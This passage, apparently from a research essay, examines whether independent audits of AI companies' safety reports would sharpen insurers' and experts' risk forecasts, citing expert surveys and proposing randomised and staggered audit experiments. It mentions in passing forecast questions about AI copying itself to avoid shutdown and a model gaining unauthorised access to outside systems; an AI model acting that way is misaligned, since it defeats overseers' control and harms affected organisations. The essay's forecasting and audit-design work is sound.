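Different panels can also give an insurer different starting points. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. The experts thought that if companies and governments carried on as usual, 18 of these risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They put the chance at 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's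 experts gave at most a one-in-four chance, by 2031, to an event that required only 50 deaths or $100 billion in losses. The comparison is rough because Saeri and colleagues also counted intangible harms, such as the collapse of democracy, and reported means rather than medians.

### Earnings and AI risk compared

Six conditions help assurance to improve earnings forecasts. Most of them are weak or missing when people estimate AI risk:

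| Condition | Earnings | AI risk | What its absence weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcome | The company publishes its earnings | A catastrophe may never happen, even if the risk was high | The effect on error |
| Quick feedback | Every few months | Possibly decades | Both |
| Many firms | Thousands | About ten | The effect on error |
| Shared standards | Accounting rules | Each company writes its own framework | Both |
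| Similar priors (starting beliefs) | Analysts start from the same past results | Estimates can differ more than a hundredfold | The effect on dispersion |
| Routine events | Last year is a fair guide to this year | There is no precedent | Both |

Assessors' risk estimates may converge after they read an assured report, but without a known outcome nobody can tell whether the estimates have become more accurate. Ten years without a catastrophe would be unsurprising whether the risk over that period had been 1% or 20%.

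Quick feedback teaches analysts which sources to trust and exposes those who use bad methods. Its absence may explain why specialists and superforecasters did little to change each other's views in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), even though they had incentives to share their best arguments for four months. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome. If so, assessors could read the same assured report and each find support for what they already believed.

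An analyst who follows many firms can learn how often assured reports turn out to be wrong. An insurer with only a few AI companies to observe may give an auditor's opinion too much or too little weight. That error would make its estimates less accurate, but it wouldn't necessarily increase disagreement among insurers, because others could make the same mistake.

Without shared standards, auditors have a harder time identifying misstatements, and readers are more likely to disagree about what the same figure means, as the sustainability raters did with injury rates.

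**Similar priors** matter mainly for agreement. Kimbrough and colleagues found that sustainability funds disagreed less about companies that published reports. They had expected that the funds might read the same report differently, because funds differ in how committed they are to sustainability and in whether they think it is profitable. People can therefore start with different views and still converge, but AI forecasters sometimes start much further apart than fund managers are likely to.

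The lack of **routine events** probably does the most damage. An auditor can remove errors from a report, but can't close the gap between what the report measures and what the assessor wants to know. Let $v_r$ be the variance that comes from errors in the report and $v_g$ the variance that comes from this gap. If the two are independent, the precision of the common information is

$$h = \frac{1}{v_r + v_g}$$

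Suppose, using invented numbers, that an audit cuts $v_r$ from 1 to 0.25. If an assessor is forecasting a model's score on a repeat of the same test, the gap is small, say $v_g = 0.2$, and the audit raises precision from 0.83 to 2.22, a factor of 2.7. If the assessor is estimating the chance of a catastrophe, $v_g$ might be 20, and the same audit raises precision by less than 4%. Whatever the exact numbers, an audit will do little for a forecast if errors in the report contribute only a small part of the forecast's uncertainty.

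### Claims that someone can score soon

The accounting evidence is therefore most relevant to claims that resolve within months. For an AI company, these include:

- **Test results.** What score will the model get when an outside laboratory repeats a test in March?
- **Incidents.** Will one of the company's models gain unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems by June?
- **Policy compliance.** Will the company run the tests its framework requires before its next release?

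The Forecasting Research Institute already asks its panel some questions that resolve quickly. The median expert expects people to report $25 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. A similar question about a single company would be more useful to its insurer.

Even these questions need careful wording. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models.

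An audit can also change the incident counts themselves. Anthropic found a fourth security incident while preparing transcripts for METR. An assessor who correctly judged the company to be fairly safe could look wrong only because the company searched harder for incidents. It would be better to score forecasts against something an outsider measures the same way at every company, such as repeated tests.

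Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show whose estimate of catastrophic risk is best. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 questions from a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, though both underestimated AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

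If assurance made insurers better at predicting incidents, we therefore couldn't conclude that it had also improved their estimates of catastrophe.

### Doubt about the report, or a different view of the world?

Assurance can reduce disagreement only to the extent that people disagree because they doubt companies' reports, or because those reports are wrong or incomplete. Such doubts seem to explain little of the disagreement about the most extreme risks.

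In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 worried about it. After eight weeks in 2023, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 20%. The groups then looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring them closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair from opposite sides, they expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

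This is close to the effect in question because it concerns an independent evaluator's finding. An auditor's opinion that a company had reported its tests correctly would presumably change people's views even less, since it would add no information about what the AI can do. The groups' deeper differences were about how the world works. The sceptics expected it to change slowly, and the worried group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. But the researchers chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so a group of insurers might reach agreement more easily.

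Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, found a similar pattern among guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They used language models to break down the guests' arguments about AI. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk rarely disagreed about current facts, and differed mainly in their forecasts and in what they thought would cause what. Current facts are most of what an auditor can confirm. (What people argue on a podcast may not be what convinced them, as the researchers acknowledge.)

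*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. A system card can help show what a model can do, but it provides little information about how those capabilities will affect the world.

None of these studies measured doubt about company reports directly. Researchers could do so by asking each assessor to estimate a company's risk twice, first as things stand and then assuming that every factual statement in its safety report is true and nothing important is missing. If the variance across assessors fell from 100 to 80, doubt about the report would account for roughly a fifth of their disagreement. If it didn't fall at all, even a perfect audit would probably do little to reduce that disagreement. The answers would be rough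 because people find hypothetical questions like this difficult, but researchers could get them without paying for an audit.

This is a guess, but the share is probably larger for next year's incidents than for human extinction, because a company's safeguards and recent record matter more over a short period.

### A randomised experiment

An experiment could measure how an auditor's opinion affects assessors' forecasts. Researchers would give every assessor the same safety report, randomly vary whether it comes with no assurance, limited assurance or reasonable assurance, and ask for forecasts that resolve within a few months. A good outcome to forecast would be the score an outside laboratory gets when it repeats the tests, because the company couldn't influence it.

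If companies don't agree to take part, researchers could test models that anyone can download, write the reports themselves and hire practitioners to carry out real engagements at both levels of assurance.

The number of people needed in each group depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, $\delta$, measured in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 between two groups at the 5% significance level,

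$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.85}{0.3^2} \approx 175$$

Three groups would therefore need about 525 people. To compare every pair of groups without raising the overall risk of a false positive, researchers would need about 700 people, or 233 per group. Limited and reasonable assurance may differ from each other by less than either differs from no assurance, and detecting a difference of 0.15 would take about 700 people in each group.

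With 175 people in each group, the experiment could also detect a drop of about a fifth in the forecasts' standard deviation if the forecasts were roughly normally distributed. Estimates of rare events usually aren't, so researchers would have to transform them first, for example by taking logarithms.

Finding 525 specialists would be hard, since even Murphy and colleagues' panel had only 339. Each person could instead read several reports with different levels of assurance. If a person's errors under two levels had a correlation of 0.5, about 88 people would be enough to compare those levels. But participants would notice what was changing and might guess what the researchers hoped to find.

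The experiment would need perhaps 20 or more reports, with a realistic mix of good and bad ones. If it used only one, the people who trusted that report most would make the best forecasts if it happened to be accurate and the worst if it happened to be misleading. Recruiting more people wouldn't solve this problem.

They should also compare the forecasts with a simple rule. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, but taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. An insurer working alone and a regulator that polls a panel might therefore get quite different benefits from assurance, so the results should cover both.

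Researchers could test whether readers trust an assurance opinion too much by planting errors in a quarter of the reports, either altering scores or removing unfavourable tests. They could warn participants and practitioners that some reports contained errors without saying which. This would also measure what share of the errors practitioners catch.

Suppose the practitioners caught 60% of the flawed reports with limited assurance and 90% with reasonable assurance, and never objected to an accurate one. After a clean opinion, the chance that a report was flawed would be about 12% with limited assurance and 3% with reasonable assurance. If readers of the limited opinions estimated that chance at 4%, they would underestimate it by about eight percentage points. Researchers could then check whether those readers also made worse forecasts.

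A fourth group could read the corrected reports without an auditor's opinion. If its forecasts were as good as those of people who also saw the opinion, the benefit would come from correcting the reports rather than from reassuring readers.

The experiment couldn't show how a company behaves when it knows an auditor is coming. Participants would also have less at stake than an insurer that could lose money on a bad estimate.

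### What six companies can show

Real audits would capture those effects, but there will be very few of them at first. All six companies in the White House accord promised to hire an auditor by the same date, so none can serve as an unaudited comparison for the others.

Suppose that three of six companies chose thorough audits and three chose light ones, and that outsiders' forecasts improved more for each of the thoroughly audited companies than for any of the others. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six. If the thoroughness of the audit made no difference, two of those 20 would give a split this clean, one in each direction, so it would occur by chance one time in ten. Even the most favourable result possible would therefore fail to meet the usual 5% significance standard on this test.

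A regression wouldn't make the comparison reliable. With five explanatory variables and a constant, it can normally fit any six companies perfectly, whether or not the variables matter. Monthly data would add rows but no companies, and a company's forecasts in March are closely related to those in February. Accounting researchers had data on thousands of companies and still couldn't fully separate the effect of good auditors from the effect of careful clients.

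Audits would be more informative if they started at different times. Researchers could then compare the change in forecast error for each newly audited company with the change for companies not yet audited. If a lottery set the order for six companies, there would be 720 possible orders, and researchers could check whether the estimated effect was larger under the real order than under nearly all the others. This test could detect a large effect, but probably not a small one.

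Staggering the audits by topic would be better still, because researchers could then compare audited and unaudited sections of the same report. An auditor might start with cybersecurity at one company and biological weapons at another, again in random order. Four topics at each of six companies would give researchers 24 sections to compare.

Both designs could understate the benefit. A company may tidy its records before its turn to be audited, or apply what it learns from the cybersecurity audit to its biology tests. The unaudited sections would then improve too, and the difference between them and the audited sections would shrink.

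Whichever design researchers use, they need outsiders to record forecasts before the first audit opinions appear. Forecasters and insurers could start now, with a separate estimate for each company and topic. The Future of Life Institute could help by publishing its seven reviewers' individual grades without names.
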